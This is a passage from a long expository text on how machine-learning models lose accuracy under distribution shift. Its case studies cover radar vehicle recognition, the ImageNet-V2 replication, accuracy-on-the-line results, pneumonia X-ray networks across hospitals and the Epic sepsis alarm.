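A test set drawn from the collection gives an estimate of a but no information about b. If a is 1% and u is 20%, the error in use could be anything from 0.8% to 20.8%. A larger test set makes the estimate of a more precise, but the gap between the best and worst case remains equal to u, or 20 points. Reweighting cannot help either, as with the applicants a lender refused. The developers rarely know u, since an opponent does not disclose how much of its equipment is new.

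A model may still do reasonably well on kinds of cases it has never seen if they resemble those it has. Developers can get some idea of how well by withholding some kinds of cases from training and testing the model on them. Shaya trained each network on some of the four viewing angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested it on the others. Every network had 230 training images per vehicle type, so adding an angle did not add data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30°, and 26% at 45°.

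Training on more angles did not help unless they were closer to the one missing from the training data. On pictures taken at 60°, a network trained only on 45° pictures scored 41.6%, while one trained on the same number of pictures split between 15°, 30° and 45° scored 36.7%. Shaya says extra angles might help if developers had much more data at each of them.

The averages make the effect of distance look more regular than it is. Among networks trained 15° away from the test angle, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%, with the worst results at 60°. Shaya suggests that shadows and other features change fastest when the radar looks down steeply, but on flat ground a shadow's length changes most at shallow angles. A more plausible explanation is layover, in which the top of a vehicle appears shifted towards the radar because it is nearer than the base and its echo returns sooner. On flat ground,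 that shift grows by about 0.3 times the vehicle's height as the radar's downward angle increases from 15° to 30°, and by about 0.7 times from 45° to 60°.

### When the library is only partly full

A military recognition system usually compares a new picture with a reference library, which may lack some vehicles at some angles. Shaya imitated this by giving the network pictures of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other ten at 15° only. The experiment rotated the groups so that each type had its 60° pictures left out at some point.

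The network correctly identified 9.0% of the missing types' pictures at 60°. When no type had any training pictures at 60°, the figure was 22.4%, so filling most of the library made recognition of the remaining vehicles worse. The network assigned 89.5% of the missing vehicles' pictures to one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. Shaya attributes this to the network learning a shortcut, in which it treated the look of a 60° picture as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30. When the missing pictures were only 15° from the nearest available ones, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

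Someone checking this system at 60° would probably use the vehicles in the library, because those are the ones with pictures, and would find 69% accuracy. This check would not measure accuracy on the other ten vehicles. The exact figures may not apply to other systems, since they come from one network, three pairs of angles and one way of grouping the vehicles, and the network was given only the brightness of the radar image.

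Shaya concludes that a gap in the library produces a confident identification of the wrong vehicle. The results support the wrong identification but not the confidence, because the experiment recorded only which vehicle the network chose. The network had to name one of the 40 types because it had no way to answer "unknown".

### The Air Force test

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, publicly described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One, the program did well when it first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was right perhaps 25% of the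 time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

No report of the test was found, so these remarks are the only evidence. It is unclear how many images the Air Force used, what counted as a correct answer, or whether the 90% was an average of the program's own scores. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change caused the failure. Later accounts have already begun to change the details, as happened with the tank legend. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the missile as surface-to-air, and in 2026 Military Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", a stronger claim than Simpson made.

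The result is at least plausible, because the usual way of calculating confidence does not measure how closely a picture resembles the training pictures. Many classifiers give each known class a raw score and then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, a difference of 2.2 between the raw scores gives the higher one 90%. Training adjusts the scores on the training pictures, but the difference can stay large when a picture is unlike any of them. It is not publicly known whether the Air Force's program worked this way.

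### What simulated pictures can supply

Developers who lack real pictures increasingly generate artificial ones. A simulator can produce any number of views from a computer model of a vehicle, at any angle and on any background. Such pictures could have broken the link between vehicle and grass in MSTAR, and they can fill gaps in a library. But it is hard to know whether they are good enough.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why this is hard. A model trained on synthetic data will work on real data only if the two share the correlations that the model uses, and usually nobody knows in advance which correlations those will be. The guidebook suggests comparing the two kinds of data with principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. This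 comparison requires some real data, and none exist for a missile that nobody has imaged. The developers can check the simulator on vehicles they own and assume that it is equally accurate for the others, but they would need real images of those others to test that assumption.

Physical models have a similar problem. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) notes the shortage of public radar data and presents radar images that the group at Cranfield University made of model vehicles about 1.5 metres long. In the 2021 study, a network trained on these models got more than 90% right on its own test. The network trained on MSTAR had relied heavily on the turrets of most of the real tanks and on the tall parts of other vehicles, but the one trained on the models did not. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the viewing angle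 or the plastic used for the model turrets may explain the difference. A good score on the models is therefore weak evidence that a network would recognise real tanks.

### What the Pentagon asks its testers to check

The guidebook, published in February 2025, tells government teams that test AI systems during development to start before there is a system to test. At that stage they can ask whether enough relevant data exist, including raw data from the environment where the system will operate and credible sources of synthetic data. The Department of Defense adds that inadequate feasibility assessments have led to some of its most costly acquisition failures.

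Once data are available, the guidebook distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the data are suitable for training and testing a model at all, for example whether the labels are correct and nobody has tampered with the data. Validation checks whether the data suit the mission. They should cover the whole range of intended use, represent it statistically and include synthetic data only if these are equivalent to real data in operation. MSTAR could pass verification and still fail validation, since a collection with ten vehicles on ten patches of grass can have perfect labels without covering the range of intended use.

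Some of the guidebook's advice would not have exposed the reliance on grass. It describes the common practice of setting aside 10 to 30% of the data for testing, and tells testers to verify that the parts are statistically similar. Similar parts share the same shortcut, so testers also need to ask the questions about coverage. The guidebook's checklist asks whether anyone has used explanation methods such as saliency maps, which can reveal a network's reliance on clutter. Shaya recommends the more direct check of publishing background-only and vehicle-only accuracy beside every headline score. This takes two extra training runs per test.

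When the intended use involves an opponent's unseen equipment, the data will often not cover it. The guidebook does not forbid using the system in that case, but it includes questions about what might happen if someone used the data beyond their approved purpose, and whether performance would decline gradually or fail suddenly at the boundary. It leaves the detailed approval rules to the department's individual branches.

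The guidebook also discusses a safeguard for systems already in use: a monitor checks whether each input lies outside the range of the training and test data and, if it does, switches to a simpler but more dependable alternative. Shaya proposes a version for radar. The angle of a picture is always known, so a system can calculate how far it is from the nearest library picture of each candidate vehicle and refer the case to a human analyst when the distance is large. This would catch many of the errors in the partial-library experiment with almost no extra effort. It would not catch a vehicle missing from the library altogether, because the information recorded with a picture does not show whether the vehicle is new.

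## ImageNet collected a second time

The radar networks did badly on scenes and angles missing from their training data, but scores can also fall when the new data come from the same source as the old and skilled people have tried to make the two match. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that had been a leading benchmark for image recognition for almost ten years. Every model they tested did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points.

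### Earlier comparisons between datasets

Researchers already knew that a model's accuracy falls when it moves from one image collection to another. For example, Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) showed this with a car recogniser. On their website, Torralba and Efros offer a game in which players match pictures with twelve datasets. Players can do better than guessing only if the datasets look different from one another, although most of them were meant to represent the same visual world. According to *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022), the pair concluded that some popular datasets, such as Caltech-101, were so biased that researchers should have retired them long before.

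Better methods and bigger datasets did not remove the problem. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) repeated the comparison using features from an early deep network. Accuracy within each collection was high, but the drop between collections was almost as large as with older methods. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) tested much larger modern collections. Because these do not share a set of labels, the researchers trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss (a measure of error). For example, on pictures from the CC collection, the loss was 1.76 for a network trained on CC and 2.20 for one trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs.

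The people who built these datasets worked separately and had no reason to copy each other's choices, but Recht and colleagues tried to follow the choices made for the original ImageNet.

### Following the original recipe

ImageNet's creators searched sites such as Flickr for pictures of each class, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the correct ones. Recht and colleagues also searched Flickr, and took only photographs that users had uploaded in a similar period. They showed workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select the ones that contained, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of these workers who selected it. It tends to be low when the object is hard to make out or the label is doubtful.

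The grids also contained some of the original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate the selection frequencies in each original class and match them in the new set. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. After removing mislabeled pictures by hand, the team had 10,000 pictures, now known as ImageNet-V2.

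The best model's accuracy fell from 83% on the old pictures to 72% on the new ones. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44%. The team estimated that the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. They also collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

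Chance cannot explain such a drop, since the 95% margin for 10,000 pictures is about one point. A more obvious suspect was overuse of the old test set, on which developers had been tuning their models for years. In that case the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost much of their lead on the new pictures. Instead, the accuracies in percent roughly followed the line

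new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures went with slightly more than one point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it went with 1.69 points. Recht and colleagues concede that if overuse of the old test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, this comparison would not have revealed it.

The remaining possibility was that the new pictures were harder. To see how much the selection rule mattered, the team made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates.

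| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr pictures, yet the choice of rule changes average accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the worst and best networks the team tested from the years after AlexNet. The first row was still puzzling. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so by that measure the new pictures should have been slightly easier.

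### How noisy readings made the new set harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to rough estimates of each picture's selection frequency, the share of all workers who would select it. Each estimate came from only ten workers. These estimates are right on average for any given picture, but using them to match pictures from two different pools introduces bias.

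Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of all workers would select a clear picture and 60% would select an unclear one. ImageNet's creators have already filtered their pictures, so 80% of them are clear, compared with 20% of the raw Flickr candidates. Now take one picture from each pool that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear picture has a 19.4% chance of this result and an unclear one has a 12.1% chance. The ImageNet picture is therefore clear with probability 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121), or about 87%, and the Flickr picture with probability 29%. Their expected true selection frequencies are 86% and 69%, although both have a measured frequency of 80%. A new set matched to ImageNet on measured frequency would therefore contain harder pictures.

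More workers per picture would reduce the bias but never quite remove it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, with n workers per picture, the new set's selection frequencies are distributed as

n/(n + α + β) × (original ImageNet) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (unfiltered Flickr),

where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the Flickr candidates. If both are 2, ten workers give a mixture that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. With forty workers, the ImageNet share rises to 91%.

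Recht and colleagues could not see the problem in their averages because they checked the match against the same readings they had used to make it. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing coins. If someone tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each, about one will come up heads every time, just as a two-headed coin would, and it takes more tosses to tell the two apart.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture, which was equivalent to making new tosses. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder after all. These workers were better paid and more carefully screened than the earlier ones, which may be why both averages rose. But the bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues rebuilt the new set using five of the original readings per picture instead of ten, the drop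 in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

They then reweighted the new pictures to have the same mix of selection frequencies as the old ones. Using the 40 readings without correction cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty readings are still noisy, so they also tried the jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one reading at a time, and got 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may come from differences between individual workers, which the model leaves out, or from changes in workers' standards over the years. The slope of the line also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. Better models may therefore have no extra advantage on the new pictures, but there is still no sign that their gains on the old ones were illusory.

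The correction explains most of the drop but does not make the models any better at classifying the new pictures. Someone who installs a classifier cannot choose pictures by how many workers would have selected them, so an accuracy of 83% applies only to pictures as clear as ImageNet's.

### Accuracy on the line

Scores on the original ImageNet test set still predicted which models would do best on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other datasets. They tested more than 3,000 models, each on data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The points usually fell close to a straight line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, accuracy on the first accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the second.

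The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues had already suggested why this scale might work. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A model with skill s gets a picture of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Averaging over all the pictures gives

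accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On the probit scale, accuracy on either test set is then a linear function of s, so the two accuracies are also linearly related. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every model's score without changing the models' ranking. The argument assumes that the same pictures are hard for all models, and Recht and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

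The pattern extended beyond deep networks and rebuilt test sets. On CIFAR-10, much older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line. In a satellite-image test from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 also followed a line when tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more data of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it.

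A developer who finds such a line can reasonably choose the model with the best old score. Predicting that model's new score is harder, because someone must first test several models on labelled data from the new distribution. However, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which models agree with one another often follows the same line, and measuring that rate requires no labels. Small leads are unreliable. In the ImageNet experiment, the model that was fourth on the old pictures, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new ones, and the original leader came third.

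### Hand's argument against small gains

More than a decade earlier, the statistician David Hand had given reasons to distrust such leads in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He argued that simple methods achieve most of the possible accuracy and that the extra gains from complicated ones may disappear in use. On ten randomly chosen datasets, he compared the best published result with linear discriminant analysis, an early method that separates classes using a weighted sum of the inputs. The simple method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Complicated methods get the rest from finer details of the data, which Hand thought were less likely to persist when the population changes.

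Hand's main example uses records of 24-month loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He built a linear classifier and a decision tree from 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers and applied both to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used the tree much earlier than that, because it takes two years to learn whether a customer has repaid the loan. By then, the bank would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree would have gone into service just as its lead began to fade.

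Hand's percentages can make large differences look small. On one dataset the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement but had an error rate of 8.3%, compared with 1.4% for the best method. Hand acknowledged this and replied that differences between small error rates are the most likely to vanish in practice. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected Hand to give more examples of complex models failing. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objected that a method can be overhyped and still be an important advance. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted Friedman's example of reading zip codes, a task whose data Hand imagined to be fairly stable. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added that classifiers can be compared without knowing the future class ratios or the costs of different errors, so these uncertainties need not make a small advantage meaningless.

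The ImageNet results go against Hand where the gains are large. The best network led a method from before deep learning by 48 points on both the old and the new pictures. On CIFAR-10, the simplest method lost 12.5 points and the best network only 2.9, the opposite of what Hand would have expected. However, ImageNet-V2 did not test change over time. The correct label for a picture of a goldfish stays the same, whereas the relation between a borrower's details and the chance of default may change with the economy. Hand's warning therefore seems sound for small leads and for populations that drift, but his bank example is weak evidence for a general rule about complicated models.

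One later result does resemble his. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared algorithms on seven groups of datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best methods designed for new distributions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported earlier to inconsistent evaluation.

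### Where the line breaks or slopes downward

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where no straight line usefully predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the original one. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one.

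Adding independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relation, so that old accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in new accuracy. It explained 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as real images. This fits a simple theory by Miller and colleagues, in which a line appears if the shift preserves the pattern of variation in the data and does not depend on the particular models. An adversary who knows the models can break the second condition by choosing changes that hurt some of them much more than others.

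In the worst case, the line slopes downward, and models with better old scores do worse on new data. For example, the brightness rule for tanks can beat the outline rule on the collected photographs but lose to it in the field. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this inverse relation in several real datasets. In these cases, researchers who choose models by their old scores will miss the ones that do best on new data.

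Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many input features unrelated to the right answer, can be enough to reverse the slope. This is plausibly because a model can fit a wrong label only by relying on irrelevant details, which then mislead it when they change. Shortcuts can make this worse by crowding out the more complicated features the model should use.

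*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 correctly labelled pictures on which models with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy did worse. The researchers chose the pictures to produce this reversal, so the set does not show how often it happens naturally. Models built on CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, did not show the reversal.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a more recent case, in which reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had specialised a model for one distribution. The model beat its baseline on similar data, but its lead shrank as the test data became less similar, and it eventually did worse than the baseline. A comparison of two models can show a reversal in ranking but cannot establish a linear relationship between scores. Nobody knows how common reversals or linear relationships are, partly because researchers have studied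 a limited range of shifts. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the newer NICO++ benchmark showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow part of that range.

### Current vision models

The accuracies in the 2019 experiment are now mainly of historical interest. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested newer models that classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. They scored 83% to 85% on the original ImageNet pictures, about the same as the best model in 2019. On a version with cleaned labels, they scored 91% to 93%, so about half of their apparent errors disappeared, although the cleaning may also have removed some ambiguous pictures.

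Models of this kind may also lose less accuracy on a rebuilt test set. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These networks lost less accuracy between the old and new pictures than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still lost some. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from learning the quirks of the old collection, and part from the new pictures being harder. Two CLIP models scored only slightly above the usual line.

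Developers still use ImageNet-V2, and *FG-CLIP 2* (2025) reports results on both it and the original. ImageNet-V2 was valuable in 2019 mainly because no developer had seen its pictures. They have now been public for seven years, so a new check for overuse would require collecting ImageNet a third time.

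## Hospital models used outside the data that built them

A medical record depends heavily on the hospital that made it, because hospitals admit different patients, buy different scanners and use different criteria for when a disease has begun. Medical researchers therefore distinguish internal tests, which use new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from a hospital whose data were not used to build the model. A neural network for interpreting chest X-rays and a widely used sepsis alarm both scored much lower in external validation, for different reasons.

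### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 X-rays came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

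Mount Sinai's rate was so high partly because most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

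A network trained on pictures from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new pictures from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well the network performed within either hospital, where its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's pictures alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that the network lost much of its skill in Indiana.

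The combined score can exceed both of its parts because many of the pairs that AUC compares in a pooled test consist of patients from different hospitals. The study's figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia pictures in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other pictures came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture would therefore do very well. With half a mark for each tie between two pictures from the same hospital,

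AUC of the hospital rule = (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861. It relies on the hospital in the way the brightness rule in the tank story relies on the weather. About 74% of the pairs in the pooled test data consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked about 98% or more of those pairs correctly, although it ranked only 80% correctly when both patients were at Mount Sinai.

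A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in scanning or image compression may be the cause.

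This shows that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used that information. To test whether it did, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
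|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two rates were equal, knowing which hospital took an image gave no information about the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on internal test data. The more the rates differed, the higher the internal score rose, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana, where knowing the hospital cannot help to tell one patient from another. Only 39 patients in Indiana had pneumonia, so each AUC there has a margin of error of about 0.09. The differences among the Indiana scores could be due to chance, but the gaps between internal and external scores in the unequal sets are too large for that.

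The experiment does not show that developers should avoid pooling data from different hospitals. With the natural data, the pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for a network trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only at NIH. The margins of error overlap, so this advantage may not be real either. Pooling certainly raised the internal score, but for a reason unrelated to recognising pneumonia.

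The networks trained at a single hospital give a cleaner measure of the loss. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai data to 0.717 on NIH data, and the NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 on NIH data to 0.695 on Mount Sinai data. For a screening programme, the effect on precision could be worse. When the team set the pooled network to catch 95% of cases, 27.9% of its alarms were correct on the pooled test but only 1.3% were correct in Indiana, mostly because pneumonia was rarer there.

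A model built and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The team learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could also use the department as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

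External validation can also miss shortcuts that exist in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis. The sepsis alarm had a similar weakness because it relied partly on signs that doctors had already acted.

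### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of more than half of American hospitals and health systems, sells a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every few minutes from a patient's records, including laboratory results and medication. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

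Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The AUC was 0.63. An alarm set at a score of 6 went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. By the study's counts, 843 of the 6,971 alarms were for patients who had sepsis, a precision of 12%. Doctors had already treated many of these patients promptly. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the alarm picked out only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

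Tech Brew (2021) and other outlets mistook the model's AUC of 0.63 for accuracy and reported that it was correct only 63% of the time. A model that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 93% of stays.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model's first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between the results to real differences between sites rather than chance. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

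The review also found an average AUC of 0.70 for Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions, slightly below the 0.73 that Epic reported. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that a hospital can easily tell when a patient has come back, whereas doctors often disagree about who has sepsis and when it started.

### When sepsis begins

Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, blamed much of the discrepancy on how Epic had defined sepsis. The company used billing codes to decide which patients had it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team instead defined sepsis using clinical criteria close to those of the US public-health and Medicare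 authorities.

A test that uses clinical criteria to decide when sepsis began can count warnings that come after a doctor already suspects it. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score may rise at 12:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:00. A test that accepts any warning before 2:00 would count this one as a success, even though it came after the doctor had ordered antibiotics.

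In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
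| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital appears either very good or no better than guessing, depending on the time cutoff the evaluators choose. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four before the patient met the criteria.

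The 0.63 reported in the 2021 study was probably still raised somewhat by predictions that relied on what doctors had already done. It almost matches the second row of the table, and Kamran and colleagues say the study used predictions made before the onset of sepsis. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* instead says that the researchers reached 0.63 by excluding scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

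Part of the fall to 0.47 arose because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes the task harder for any model, not just one that copies doctors. For comparison, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from clinicians. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The method also puts the alarm at a disadvantage because it uses each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients who were not treated for sepsis had much longer to reach a high score. That could explain why the alarm's AUC was slightly below 0.5. Still, there is little doubt that the first version rarely gave Michigan's doctors useful advance notice.

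In another study, reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher, more accurate alarm thresholds. Even an alarm that perfectly predicted the formal onset of sepsis might come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many developers use as the training label.

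### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach, without the analysis and tuning needed before real use. Epic also said that Michigan had set a low alarm threshold, which would produce more false alarms, and that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. It cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

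The complaint about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. The AUC would have stayed the same because it does not depend on a threshold. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, according to Kamran and colleagues. The point about tuning is better, since refitting the model to Michigan's patients might have improved its ranking of them. The claim about deaths is a separate issue, because an alarm that ranks patients poorly could still save lives if it made staff act faster.

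### More alarms during the pandemic

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) documented an increase in alarms from the Epic model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood tests, which are also signs of sepsis, so many more of the model's inputs looked like sepsis even though nobody had changed the model.

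AUC would not necessarily reveal such a change. Kamran and colleagues note that earlier work found similar AUCs for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alarms. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every patient's score rose by two points, the order would stay the same, but with an alarm threshold of 6, patients who used to score 4 or 5 would now set off alarms. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not notice that its nurses were answering far more alarms. Some of the extra alarms may have been justified, since severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis.

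### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

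| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
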